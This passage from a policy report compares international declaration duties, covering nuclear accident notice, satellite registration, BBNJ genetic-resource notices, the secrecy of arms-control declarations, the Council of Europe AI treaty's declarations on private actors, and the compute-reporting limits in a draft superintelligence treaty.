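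Occupation can make it unclear which state must give notice. The duty falls on the state with "jurisdiction or control" over the people running the plant. Ukraine has jurisdiction over the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station, but Russia has controlled it since March 2022. After an accident, both governments might have to give notice, or each might leave it to the other.

### Registering a satellite

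The UN has kept a register of space objects since 1962. Registration was voluntary at first, but the Registration Convention, which opened for signature in 1975 and took effect in 1976, required its parties to register their space objects. According to *United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space*, a page by the UN's space office (UNOOSA), the register began as an aid to diplomats discussing space but became a way to identify which state is responsible for an object and liable for the damage it does.

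Registration has two steps. The launching state first enters the object in its own national register. It then sends these details to the UN Secretary-General:

- the name of the launching state or states;
- a designator or registration number;
- the date and place of launch;
- the basic orbit, meaning how long one circuit takes, how far the orbit tilts from the equator, and its highest and lowest points;
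- the object's general function.

A state counts as a launching state if it launches the object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility. If a German company's satellite is launched from New Zealand on an American company's rocket, three governments may qualify, and they must agree on which one will register it. The registering state must also report, as far as feasible, when the object is no longer in orbit.

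The convention requires governments to send the details "as soon as practicable" but sets no deadline in days. American rules are stricter for companies, giving a licensed launch operator 30 days after a launch to send its data to the Federal Aviation Administration. The UN can then take months to process a filing. The United Nations' *Information furnished in conformity with the Convention on Registration of Objects Launched* (2025) contains an American filing sent on 29 September 2025. The UN dated its own version 23 December, and on 23 February 2026 UNOOSA still listed the filing among 24 that it was processing. The delay does little harm, because nobody relies on the register to avoid a collision. Operators use tracking data instead, and a large satellite can change its orbit several times before its registration appears.

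### Thousands of satellites and one operator

States have registered about 85% of the satellites, probes and crewed craft ever launched into orbit or beyond, according to UNOOSA. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2026) counted about 28,570 satellites placed in Earth orbit by 2 November 2026. If 15% of those are unregistered, the register is missing around 4,300 satellites, although some are recent launches whose registration is probably still in progress.

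ESA put the number of satellites still working at about 15,800. ATC Network's *Nearly 17,000 active satellites now orbit the Earth* gives a higher figure, perhaps because analysts differ on when a satellite counts as active. Both totals are up from fewer than 2,000 in about 2019. Most of the growth comes from SpaceX's Starlink internet service. Trade & Industry Development's *Survey Says Orbital Traffic Surges* gives an earlier count of 13,026 active satellites, of which 8,366 (64%) were Starlink's.

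This growth has not overwhelmed the register. States registered a record 2,636 satellites in 2025, according to a UNOOSA post reproduced by Gondola. A constellation is in some ways easier to register than the same number of satellites from a hundred universities, since one company holds all the data and one government can file it in batches. But the register's completeness now depends heavily on SpaceX and the American government keeping up. The satellites also don't last long, and each one that comes down should lead to another notice. ATC Network counts 914 that came down within twelve months, 507 of them Starlinks.

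Private ownership causes more trouble when a satellite is transferred. When the Dutch company New Skies acquired satellites already in orbit, the Netherlands said it was not a launching state and so would not register them. The convention has no procedure for replacing the original state with the new owner's, so the register may list a government that no longer supervises the operator.

The Outer Space Treaty makes a state responsible for its private space operators and requires it to authorise and supervise them, so a government can demand registration data as a condition of a satellite company's licence. A missing entry is therefore more likely to be the fault of a ministry than of a company. UNOOSA seems to agree, since it began its project to improve registration, described in *The Registration Project*, in 2023 by interviewing governments about how they register objects.

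Outsiders can check much of what is in the register, because radars and telescopes regularly track about 47,360 objects. Anyone can compare the catalogue of tracked objects with the register to find what is missing from it. An object's "general function" is harder to check, and governments often describe military satellites in terms so vague that they could apply to almost any satellite.

### Samples from the high seas

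Animals and microbes from the deep sea carry genes that companies can use in medicines, enzymes and cosmetics. Only a few countries can afford to collect them, and many developing countries wanted a share of the benefits from material collected in international waters. Part II of the agreement on marine biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction (BBNJ) is meant to track this material from collection at sea to commercial sale.

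Article 12 of the *Agreement under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2023) calls for notices at three stages. The notices go to the Clearing-House Mechanism, a planned online platform that is also meant to make the information public.

| Stage | When notice is due | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Before collection | Six months ahead, or as early as possible | Purpose, area, methods, ship, dates, sponsors, a data plan and openings for foreign scientists |
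| After collection | As soon as available, and within one year | Where the samples and sequence data are, and the exact location and depth they came from |
| Use | As soon as available | Where to find publications, patents and products, who holds the original sample, and any available sales figures |

When the first notice arrives, the clearing-house should automatically generate a "BBNJ" standardised batch identifier, which must then accompany the material. Suppose a university plans to collect sponges from the deep Atlantic in July 2028. The notice is due in January, and the university receives an identifier in return. A follow-up notice, due by July 2029, must identify the museum that holds the sponges and the database that holds their DNA sequences. If a company finds a useful enzyme in one of those sequences in 2031 and patents it, the company's government must ensure that the clearing-house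 receives details of where to find the patent and, once the enzyme is on sale, any available sales information.

Genetic material is hardest to trace between the database and the company. A physical sample such as a sponge stays in a museum with its label, but anyone can copy a sequence, combine it with others and lose the identifier. The agreement allows for this by requiring the identifier only "if available", and notices about the use of sequence data only "where practicable". Databases must report every two years on access to material linked to the identifiers, but these reports give totals and need not name the users. Companies in countries outside the agreement have no obligations under it.

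Some material has no identifier because scientists collected it years ago. The agreement covers new uses of such material unless a party opts out when it joins. Belgium has opted out, according to the United Nations list of declarations, and the Swedish government has proposed doing the same, according to Miljö & Utveckling's *Sverige föreslås ansluta sig till globalt havsavtal*. Fishing and military activities are also largely exempt.

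### What the first conference still has to decide

The agreement took effect on 17 January 2026, but the conference of its parties has made no decisions yet. It will first meet in New York from 11 to 22 January 2027. The agreement had 104 parties by late 2026, according to allAfrica's *African States Must Help Write the Rules At the First BBNJ COP*.

A preparatory commission held its last session in March and April 2026. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 March* (2026), most delegations that spoke favoured one central clearing-house, which could later add regional branches. UNESCO's ocean science commission offered to build a working version in time for the conference and a fully tested one for the next. One group of countries worried that a prototype would lock in choices that belong to the conference. The commission agreed to invite offers from anyone interested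 and to have a prototype built "without prejudice" to what the conference decides. In September, *Call for Expression of Interest for the Webinar on BBNJ Clearing House* (Di Dio, 2026) still sought people to explain the functions of the platform, which it described as "future".

The duty to notify began before there was a platform to generate identifiers. Ireland sent the first notice before a collection on 16 July 2026, and the United Nations gave it an interim reference number, as its *Pre-collection notification under article 12, paragraph 2* (2026) shows. A second notice went out to the parties on 13 October, and the UN's *Notifications* (2026) page lists no others. Two notices in nine months is probably fewer than the number of expeditions that collected living material. But many states joined only during the year, and nobody publishes a list of such expeditions, so we can't tell how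 many notices are missing.

The agreement obliges each party to ensure that the clearing-house gets the information, but it also leaves unclear whether a ministry or a scientist should send it. A policy brief summarised in MARBLES's *IUCN new policy brief on the BBNJ Agreement's Clearing House Mechanism* recommends letting both file, with an automatic alert to the national authority whenever a scientist does. That seems the better choice, because the scientist knows the facts and a small ministry may not have the staff to re-enter them. National rules already differ. Britain asks for seven months' notice instead of six, according to CETAF's *BBNJ Implementation on MGR and DSI* (2026), a training presentation for natural history collections.

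The conference will eventually have to choose how users pay, and its choice will affect how honestly they report. For now, developed countries pay a yearly sum equal to half of their contribution to the agreement's budget, whatever their companies do with the samples. The conference could replace this with a percentage of sales, but a company could then avoid paying by dropping the identifier instead of reporting its product. The agreement also allows a fee based on a country's overall level of activity, which would give individual companies much less reason to hide what they use.

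### Comparing the three duties

| | Nuclear accident | Space object | Marine genetic material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A release that may cross a border and matter for another state's safety | An object launched into orbit or beyond | A planned collection, then the collection itself, then use |
| Deadline | "Forthwith" | "As soon as practicable" | Six months before if possible, within a year after, then as results appear |
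| Who reports | The state responsible for the plant | The launching state that registers the object | Each party ensures it, and national law can pass the task to scientists and companies |
| Who has the facts | The plant's operator | The satellite's owner and the launch company | Research institutes, then laboratories and companies |
| Outside check | Radiation detectors abroad | Radars and telescopes | Publications and patents, if they mention the source |

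The trigger for notification is clearest for space objects, since an object either reached orbit or did not. After a nuclear accident, an embarrassed government has to predict whether its neighbours will be harmed. For genetic material, a planned expedition to collect it is easy to recognise, but "use" of a gene can mean years of laboratory work with no obvious starting date.

The deadlines are loosest for the notices where delay does the least harm. A satellite's registration can arrive months late without much harm, whereas a day's delay after a reactor accident can make iodine tablets nearly useless. Oddly, the nuclear convention still sets no limit in hours. Its drafters may have feared that a government would wait until the deadline, but they could have required notice immediately and no later than, say, two hours after declaring an emergency at the plant.

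All three duties depend on operators reporting to their governments, and governments have very different means of getting them to do so. Nuclear plants and satellites need licences, which can include a duty to report. A research ship often needs public money, and a funding agency could ask for the batch identifier before it pays. A company can download a genetic sequence without permission and may not deal with an official until it applies for a patent, so patent offices would be a good place to ask where the sequence came from.

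## Who may read what states declare

Under a treaty, declarations can be published, shared only among the parties, or held by an implementing body that tells other governments little beyond its conclusions. Companies and ministries have less reason to withhold information if they trust those who read it to keep it confidential. Restricting access lowers the risk that trade secrets leak, but it also means fewer people might notice an omission.

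| Filing | Who sees the full text | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Landmine report | Anyone | The report |
| Biological weapons return | All parties, with a password | The return, if the state agrees |
| Chemical weapons declaration | The OPCW and the other parties | Mostly totals and general reports |
| Nuclear safeguards declaration | The IAEA | The agency's conclusions, with more detail in disputed cases |

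### Chemical declarations

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a separate annex on secrecy. Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, information is confidential if the state that supplied it says so, or if the OPCW's head judges that releasing it could harm that state or the working of the treaty. The state also chooses how sensitive its information is. The organisation's confidentiality policy, OPCW (2017), has three levels:

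- **Restricted:** a leak would be "prejudicial" to the treaty, a state or a company.
- **Protected:** a leak could do substantial damage. Unpublished details of a production process are an example.
- **Highly Protected:** a leak would do serious damage. Examples are customer lists, site plans and samples.

A state may classify its declaration at any of the three levels. The classification lasts indefinitely unless the state sets an end date, and the OPCW can't lower it without the state's written consent.

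A document's classification level determines how carefully people must handle it, but not who may have it. All parties routinely receive one another's weapons and industry declarations, which they need to judge compliance. A state can't prevent this by marking its declaration Highly Protected, and the policy forbids states from using secrecy to conceal a breach.

Inspectors can read some of the most sensitive papers, such as process diagrams, only at the plant, where the papers stay under lock and key. They may not record anything they happen to see that is unrelated to the treaty. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after their employment ends, and the annex bans them from disclosing secrets even after that. The OPCW must give a state at least 30 days' notice before it clears an employee to see confidential information about that state.

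If a party alleges a leak, the OPCW's head must investigate promptly. He can discipline staff and, in serious cases, waive their immunity so that a court can try them. A commission appointed by the parties considers breaches that involve both a state and the organisation. But the annex exempts the OPCW from liability for leaks by its staff, so a company whose valuable formula they leaked could not expect compensation from the organisation.

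The OPCW may publish general information, and anything else that the state concerned agrees to release. Outsiders can therefore learn how many chemical transfers had mismatched figures from the countries involved, but not which countries those were. They could learn more about Syria's declaration, because the OPCW published a list of chemicals that Syria had declared. Dan Kaszeta, an independent chemical weapons specialist, noticed that the list included hexamine, which UN investigators had also found in samples from Ghouta. He argued that Syria had used hexamine to make sarin, and later investigations supported his argument.

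### Nuclear declarations

The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement is stricter. The agency may give specific information to its Board and to staff who need it, but it may not pass a country's declaration to that country's neighbours. It publishes its overall conclusions each year, and its reports on disputed cases such as Iran contain much more detail.

Outside analysts can still find sites, though they can't tell whether a state has declared them. In August 2002 an Iranian exile group announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear plant at Natanz. That December the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, identified it on commercial satellite images as a probable enrichment plant. The IAEA knew what Iran had declared and could ask about the difference between that and what the analysts had found. Its head visited Natanz in February 2003.

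Nine countries have also agreed to publish their civil plutonium stocks every year. China stopped sending its figures after 2017, and outsiders could see the gap without anyone leaking a document.

### Landmine reports and biological returns

The landmine treaty requires the UN Secretary-General only to send the reports to the parties, but the UN also posts them online, so campaigners can challenge the figures. Turkmenistan reported that it was keeping 69,200 mines for training, although the treaty allows only the "minimum number absolutely necessary". The International Campaign to Ban Landmines objected, and Turkmenistan destroyed the mines in 2004.

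Each state decides whether to make its biological weapons return public. UNODA's *CBM Report Submissions* page links to a return only if the state has consented. Shearer and colleagues counted 104 returns for 2023, of which 31 were public. Those 31 came from about a sixth of the treaty's parties. Belgium and the United States each filed two versions, one public and one restricted.

Outsiders can compare the public returns with scientific papers and laboratory websites, but they can't see the other 73 returns. Few governments read those, and the support unit doesn't check them.

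### The protocol that failed in 2001

In 1995 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would have made declarations compulsory and sent inspectors to check them. The chair, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, proposed a compromise text in March 2001. Under it, states would have declared the laboratories and plants most relevant to the treaty, and inspectors would have visited some of these at random.

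The visits would have been fairly mild. According to Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001) in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, each country would have received at most seven random visits a year, each lasting up to two days with no more than four visitors. The host would have controlled access, and the visitors could not have taken samples. The American biologist Rosenberg, defending the text in *Allergic Reaction*, wrote that the declarations required no confidential information.

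The United States rejected the Biological Weapons Protocol on 25 July 2001. Its chief negotiator, Donald Mahley, said in the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) that a drug plant's total capacity can reveal the size of its market, and its layout can reveal how it produces more cheaply than rivals. A company would have to hide so much that its precautions could look suspicious, and visitors might still work out its secrets. He also said the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of potentially relevant sites, so no list could stay complete for long.

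Biology does make theft easier. A bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram and can copy itself every 15 minutes, according to UNODA (2021) slides for diplomats. A visitor who smuggled out one living cell of a company's production strain could in principle grow the strain at home. *Strengthening the BWC* (Tucker 1998) cites a valuation of more than $1 billion for the DNA sequences in the microbe that makes human insulin. The ban on sampling would have removed the most obvious way to take such a cell.

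PhRMA, the American drug industry's main association, wanted no routine visits. It would have accepted inspections only after an accusation, with the approval of three quarters of the protocol's governing council, and wanted companies to have the final say on what was proprietary. Companies had become more wary after a Russian visit to a Pfizer plant in Indiana in February 1994, which the State Department had handled badly. The visit was part of the exchange that followed Yeltsin's admission.

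The pharmaceutical industry might have taken a different position if it had been included earlier. American negotiators brought the chemical industry's association into the chemical weapons talks in 1978. Tucker reports that the association helped shape the confidentiality rules and then gave the treaty its "unqualified support", which was crucial in the Senate. By contrast, the White House largely excluded PhRMA, the pharmaceutical industry's association, from the biological weapons talks until the late 1990s.

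Trade secrets were only part of the American objection. Rosenberg accuses officials of encouraging companies' complaints and using them to hide the government's own concerns. This is plausible, because the Pentagon and the CIA had secret biodefence work to protect. Six weeks after Mahley's statement, the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ plant in Nevada from commercial parts. The United States had not reported these projects in its annual returns.

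The CBW Conventions Bulletin (2001) argued that routine declarations of the location and general nature of such work would generally reassure other governments. If the same facts leaked, officials elsewhere could use them to argue for starting provocative or banned work of their own.

The talks soon collapsed. Over 50 of the roughly 55 participating governments had just backed Tóth's text as the basis for an agreement, but they were further from one than this suggests. Rosenberg lists China, Libya, Cuba, Iran and Pakistan as having significant objections, and Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Modest Progress* describes hard-line non-aligned states as no keener on a protocol than the United States. The protocol might well have failed anyway. Dando and Whitby (2025), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*, consider the two decades since then wasted, though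 Dando is not a neutral judge because he co-wrote the 2001 reply to Mahley.

### What the trial visits found

Pearson and colleagues list eleven reports on practice visits between 1996 and 2000. Countries as different as Britain, Iran and Switzerland tried them at vaccine plants, drug companies and other sites, and Spain and Australia tried them at biodefence facilities. Rosenberg counts twelve visits and says the conclusion each time was that hosts could protect confidential information.

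The United States gave the negotiators no official reports of its own. But VERTIC, a London research group, writes in BWPP's *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011* (2011) that American trials in 1995 and 1996 found that the loss of information was a problem. British trials found that "managed access" could offset it. Under managed access, the host and the inspectors negotiate what the inspectors will see. For example, staff might cover a machine with a cloth and offer another way to answer the inspectors' question.

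The favourable trials are only moderately good evidence, because many of the hosts wanted a protocol and their visitors had little reason to steal anything. Mahley himself provided better evidence in September 2000, when he told Congress that inspections under the chemical treaty had not sacrificed military or commercial secrets. He was confident of achieving equal protection in biology by the time a protocol was in place. In his statement ten months later, he did not explain what had changed.

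Pearson and colleagues also point out that the US Food and Drug Administration carries out about 22,000 inspections a year, so a few more would add little burden. This is a good answer to concerns about cost but a weaker one to concerns about secrecy, since a company may trust American regulators more than foreign inspectors.

A group of senior scientists from the American drug industry thought inspections could be effective without exposing trade secrets. But they gave the 2001 text a "D" because it allowed too few inspectors and too short a tour, as Amy Smithson reports in the BWPP discussion. In a project published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, they planned trial inspections to test their own, tougher approach, but by 2011 the US government had not resumed trials.

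Their verdict suggests that Mahley's trade-secret objection was weaker than his argument that the visits would find little. But the United States was partly responsible for the visits' limits. Rosenberg reports that it had insisted on the ban on sampling, the host's control of access and the loopholes for biodefence sites.

### When a list becomes a map

A list of places that hold plutonium or dangerous germs could help a thief or an attacker, and a confidential declaration can leak before it reaches the implementing body. In 2009 the US Government Printing Office accidentally posted online a draft of the country's declaration to the IAEA, with details of hundreds of civilian nuclear sites. Officials said it contained nothing classified, but the energy secretary promised to look closely at security at the sites.

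Governments may worry more about other governments reading their declarations. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention see one another's declarations, so its secrecy rules do little to reassure a state that fears an air attack by another party. Keeping declarations within an agency reduces the risk but does not remove it. In 1999 American officials acknowledged that their intelligence services had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for spying.

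The landmine treaty reduces the danger by limiting what states have to declare. They report where the mined areas are, which helps people avoid them, but they don't have to report where they store their stockpiled mines. Public reports therefore need not reveal depot locations to potential thieves.

Another option is to leave sensitive sites off the list, as the United States wanted for much of its biodefence work. An article published by the Arms Control Association warned that exempted facilities would attract suspicion, which could cancel out the reassurance from other declarations. A confidential entry seems better than an exemption, because inspectors can at least ask about a site they know exists.

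### Does secrecy produce fuller declarations?

Confidentiality probably does lead honest states with something valuable to protect to declare more. The chemical industry accepted declarations and inspections of individual plants under a treaty with strong confidentiality rules. The United States and Belgium have also filed two biological returns, one public and one for other treaty parties, which suggests that some governments will tell other parties things they won't tell the public.

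But North Korea and Assad's Syria both left things out of their declarations, even though they filed them under confidentiality rules. They wanted to hide those things from the inspectors themselves, so a promise not to tell anyone else gave them no reason to declare them.

Publicity has a better record of exposing problems, although the evidence is only a handful of cases. A public report revealed Turkmenistan's training mines. The Natanz case shows that outsiders can help even when they can't read the declaration, if an agency can compare their findings with it and demand an explanation. Publication therefore matters most where no such agency exists.

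By that standard, the arrangement for biological returns is wrong, since most are closed to the public and no inspectorate checks them. Publishing them would let universities and campaigners do some of the checking for free. The main risk is that some governments, nobody knows how many, would stop filing or report less. The parties could find out how many fairly safely by making publication the default, while letting any state opt out or keep sensitive details in a restricted version.

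## The declaration required by the Council of Europe's AI treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 and is the first binding international treaty on AI. It obliges governments to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but lets them choose how to meet this obligation for private companies. Each party must declare its choice when it joins and later report what it has done.

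### What a party has to file

In the treaty text published by the Council of Europe (2024), Article 3 separates public bodies from private ones. Public authorities, and companies acting on their behalf, come under the whole treaty. If a city hires a firm to screen benefit claims with AI, the treaty's rules apply to that work. For all other private actors, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a manner that fits the treaty's purpose. It can do this in either of two ways:

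- by applying the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI to private actors;
- by taking "other appropriate measures".

Those five chapters contain most of the treaty's substance, including rules on transparency, discrimination, privacy, risk assessment and remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated. A party must specify its choice in a declaration to the Secretary General of the Council of Europe, who is the depositary. It can file the declaration when it signs or when it deposits its ratification. This is a joining declaration, like the one on the minimum age for military recruits, but a party may amend it at any time and switch from the first option to the second.

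States have few other ways to adjust their duties. Article 34 permits only one reservation, for federal states whose regions control some of the relevant law.

Article 36 requires the Secretary General to circulate each declaration to the parties, the signatories, all members of the Council of Europe and several others. According to the explanatory report issued with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024), this will happen immediately. The treaty does not specify what happens if a ratification arrives without a declaration. The Secretary General would probably ask for one before accepting the deposit, as the UN Secretary-General does when papers are incomplete.

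Under Article 24, each party must also report within two years of joining, and "periodically" after that, on what it has done about public authorities and private actors. These reports should be more useful than the declarations, because a government has to describe its actions, not just pick an option. But the treaty doesn't set the interval between later reports, and it leaves the format to the Conference of the Parties, a meeting of all member governments, which must adopt its own rules by consensus within a year of the treaty's entry into force.

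If the last ratification needed arrived on 10 March 2027, the treaty would take effect on 1 July 2027. The Conference would have until July 2028 to adopt its rules, and the first reports would be due by July 2029.

Nobody outside a country has the job of checking whether its report is true. The Conference can discuss problems, including the effects of declarations, and make non-binding recommendations. Parties must settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and the treaty has no penalty for a missing or empty report. Each party must have an independent domestic body to oversee compliance, and that body is probably the most likely to notice if the government's report is wrong.

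### Three declarations

The Dutch government's Treaty Database page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces the three declarations that governments and the EU have filed about private companies.

| Filed by | Date | Choice | Measures named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 5 September 2024, at signature | Apply Chapters II to VI | None |
| Ukraine | 15 May 2025, at signature | Other appropriate measures | None |
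| European Union | 15 May 2026, at ratification | Apply Chapters II to VI | The EU's AI Act, with other EU law where relevant |

Norway filed a one-sentence declaration in the treaty's own words. Norway states that it intends to hold companies to the same principles as ministries, but does not name the law that will do this or the regulator that will enforce it.

Ukraine's sentence on companies is longer but less informative, because "other appropriate measures" could mean almost anything from a criminal statute to a code of conduct. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, a party does not necessarily need new legislation and may use administrative or voluntary measures. (Ukraine also declared that the treaty will not apply in territory under Russian occupation until it regains control. That is reasonable, since it cannot regulate companies there.)

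It is debatable whether Ukraine has declared enough. Article 3 requires a party to specify "how it intends to implement" its duty, which could mean that it has to describe its measures. According to the explanatory report, the declaration is meant to provide legal certainty and transparency, and nobody can be certain about measures that a government has not named. But the article then offers two options, so a state can plausibly argue that choosing one is enough. The Dutch database records no objection to Ukraine's declaration. If other states copy it and nobody objects, the less demanding reading will probably prevail.

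The EU's declaration is much more informative because it names the AI Act, a law adopted in 2024 that regulates AI systems according to their risk. Any company or foreign government can read the Act to see which systems it covers and what it requires.

The EU promised less than Norway. Its declaration covers private actors that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU, but only through the AI Act and other EU law. If the EU weakens the Act, it also weakens how it applies the treaty to companies, without having to file a new declaration. The proposed decision to join, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025), would have the EU carry out the treaty "exclusively" through these laws, so the declaration describes rules the EU already had.

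Even so, the EU deposited the text almost ten months after it appeared, on 22 July 2025, in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the conclusion, on behalf of the European Union* (2025). In between, the European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

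These declarations mostly state intentions, so they can hardly be false from the start, as Syria's chemical inventory was. Other governments can only wait to see whether a party does what it chose to do. Even that will be difficult in Ukraine's case, because its declaration contains nothing specific to compare with its conduct.

### How companies became a matter of choice

The first drafts of the treaty, from 2022 and early 2023, covered AI whether a public body or a company was responsible for it. Negotiators dropped this scope in a July 2023 draft. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) uses interviews to reconstruct the dispute behind the change.

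Negotiators argued over whether the treaty should apply to companies unless a state opted out, or only if a state opted in. The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, wanted the opt-out model. The United States would accept binding rules only for government bodies and companies working for them. Congress was still debating how to regulate AI, and the Biden administration could not promise to regulate companies beyond its existing powers. Canada, Japan and Britain supported the American position.

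The EU could give way because the AI Act would bind companies in Europe regardless of the treaty. Many member states, including Germany, France and Spain, also cared more about attracting members than about a strict text. In return, the Commission secured the requirement that each party explain what it will do about companies. Hoxtell adds that the compromise let the United States sign without openly exempting its companies from a human rights treaty.

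Companies did not need to fight hard. American firms expected no new rules from the treaty, and European firms would have to follow the AI Act anyway. Far fewer company representatives came to the plenary meetings after the July 2023 draft came out.

Hoxtell calls the result an opt-in and describes the private sector as largely exempt. *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us*, an article on the political science blog The Loop, takes the more favourable view that the treaty regulates companies and offers states two ways to do it. The treaty's text supports a reading between these two. Every party has a duty to address the risks from private AI, so none may declare that it will do nothing. But if voluntary measures can satisfy that duty, other parties would find it very hard to show that a government had broken it.

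### What stays out of the reports

The Article 24 reports cover only what parties do under Article 3, so anything that Article 3 leaves out of the treaty also stays out of the reports. It has three exclusions:

- **National security.** A party need not apply the treaty to AI activities that protect its national security interests, though these must still respect international law, including human rights law.
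- **National defence.** The treaty does not cover it at all.
- **Research and development.** The treaty does not cover work on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

A government can therefore omit its army's targeting software and its intelligence agencies' surveillance tools. According to the explanatory report, the security exclusion depends on what the AI is for, not who runs it, so a private contractor's work for an intelligence agency can also be omitted. Ordinary policing remains covered, so if the police and an intelligence agency use the same face-recognition program, the government would have to account only for the police's use.

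Each party initially decides what counts as national security, and no outside body can inspect what it withholds. A reader of a short report therefore could not tell whether the government had little AI for national security or a great deal.

The two sides had reversed positions on national security. The United States wanted the treaty to cover it, according to Hoxtell, partly so that governments that disrespect human rights, such as China's, could not join without accepting limits on their security services. The Commission had no mandate to agree, because EU governments had insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act as well. The Americans eventually gave in.

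For most products, the research exclusion only postpones the duty to comply with the treaty. According to the explanatory report, once a system is made available for use, its design and development should in principle comply too. But the treaty does not define "made available for use". A company that kept a powerful model for its own staff could argue that it had not made the model available to anyone, and its government might then have nothing to report.

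Article 25 partly fills this gap. Parties must, "as appropriate", exchange relevant information on AI's effects on human rights and democracy, including risks that have come up in research. A government that learned of an alarming experiment could use this article to inform the others, and arguably should. But the article sets no deadline and doesn't list events that require a notice, so the duty is much weaker than the one to report a nuclear accident "forthwith".

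Even for AI that the treaty covers, parties report on their own laws and policies. They do not have to list AI systems, their developers or their training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model). A government could therefore file an honest and complete report without mentioning the country's most capable model.

### Signatures without ratifications

The treaty is not yet in force. As of 23 October 2026, the Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification. The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026).

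Five ratifications are necessary for the treaty to enter into force, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The only one so far is from the EU, which is not a member, so at least three of the remaining four must come from members. The EU signed for all 27 of its countries, so none of them has signed separately. The three will therefore probably have to come from the Council's other 19 members, 15 of which have signed.

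Nobody had ratified the treaty by 1 November 2025, though some web pages say otherwise. *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024), in an update from August 2025, reports that the treaty had enough ratifications, including those of Britain, France and Norway, and would enter into force on that date. The treaty takes effect at least three months after the fifth ratification, so it would have needed that ratification by the end of August 2026 to be in force in early December. In late September, the Hungarian news site Portfolio still counted only the EU's.

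Until the treaty takes effect, there is no Conference of the Parties and no report is due. Signatories have only the general duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. Portfolio describes an argument by Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, that the treaty is "expressive hard law", meaning it is binding in form but so far mostly a signal. By signing, a government can show support for rights-based AI rules without having to change its own rules.

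The article gives two reasons for the slow pace. Ratifying takes much more work at home than signing, and some governments may be wary of a Conference that could gradually narrow their freedom to regulate AI. The EU could move first because it already had its own law.

### Is a declared choice worth having?

The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly regretted that the treaty "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. Civil society groups argued during the negotiations that most of the risks come from the private sector.

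A more basic objection is that each party largely writes its own obligation and can rewrite it at any time. When states choose a minimum age for military recruits, they must at least stay within a fixed limit that anyone can check. The AI treaty's minimum requirement is to address risks in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, and governments could argue indefinitely about whether a party has met it.

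Defenders of the compromise can reply that a stricter treaty would have had fewer members. American negotiators insisted that they could not sign without the compromise. The declaration also puts each government's choice on record for voters and other parties to see, and the Secretary General must circulate any change. The drafters expected parties choosing "other measures" to develop their approach over time, so a party could later replace a weak first declaration with a stronger one.

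The compromise did attract signatures from the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. Negotiators weakened the treaty to accommodate these four governments, but none has ratified it, so it does not yet bind them. Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump.

Eighteen of the 21 signatories, including all four governments that pressed hardest for the choice, have not yet filed a declaration about companies. The treaty allows them to wait until they ratify. If it had required the declaration at signature, their positions would already be public, although some might have refused to sign.

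The critics therefore have the better case for now. The treaty's first parties could change this when they set the format for the Article 24 reports. If they required each government to name its measures, the companies they cover and the authority that enforces them, other parties would have something to check, even after a declaration as vague as Ukraine's. Hoxtell warns that demanding too much disclosure could scare off states that have not yet ratified. These three requirements seem modest enough to be worth that risk, and the EU, which has already named its law, could meet them easily.

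## What proposed AI agreements would have states declare

Under the Council of Europe's treaty, governments will report on their own laws. Proposals for a stricter AI agreement would have them report on chips, data centres, training runs, models and incidents instead. No government has adopted one, but European and Californian law already requires companies to report some of the same facts. In September 2026, the United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

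### The draft superintelligence agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a full treaty text with commentary on each article. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that is concerned that superintelligence (AI far better than people at all mental tasks) could cause human extinction. Their treaty would ban building superintelligence and restrict much of the training and research that could lead to it. The United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council, and perhaps the only ones for a time.

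The draft limits training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require permission for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would not need permission. These limits are low enough that the ban would have stopped DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

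The draft measures chips against Nvidia's H100 processor. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility.

| What a state declares | When | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Chip clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Within 120 days of the treaty's start, then every 90 days | Location, type, number, serial numbers and connections |
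| A planned transfer of AI chips | At least 14 days before | The move itself, which needs approval and which inspectors may watch |
| A training run above 10^22 FLOP | Before it starts | All training code and data, and an estimate of the compute |
| A run above the limits that a state discovers | On discovery | The run, which the state must also halt |

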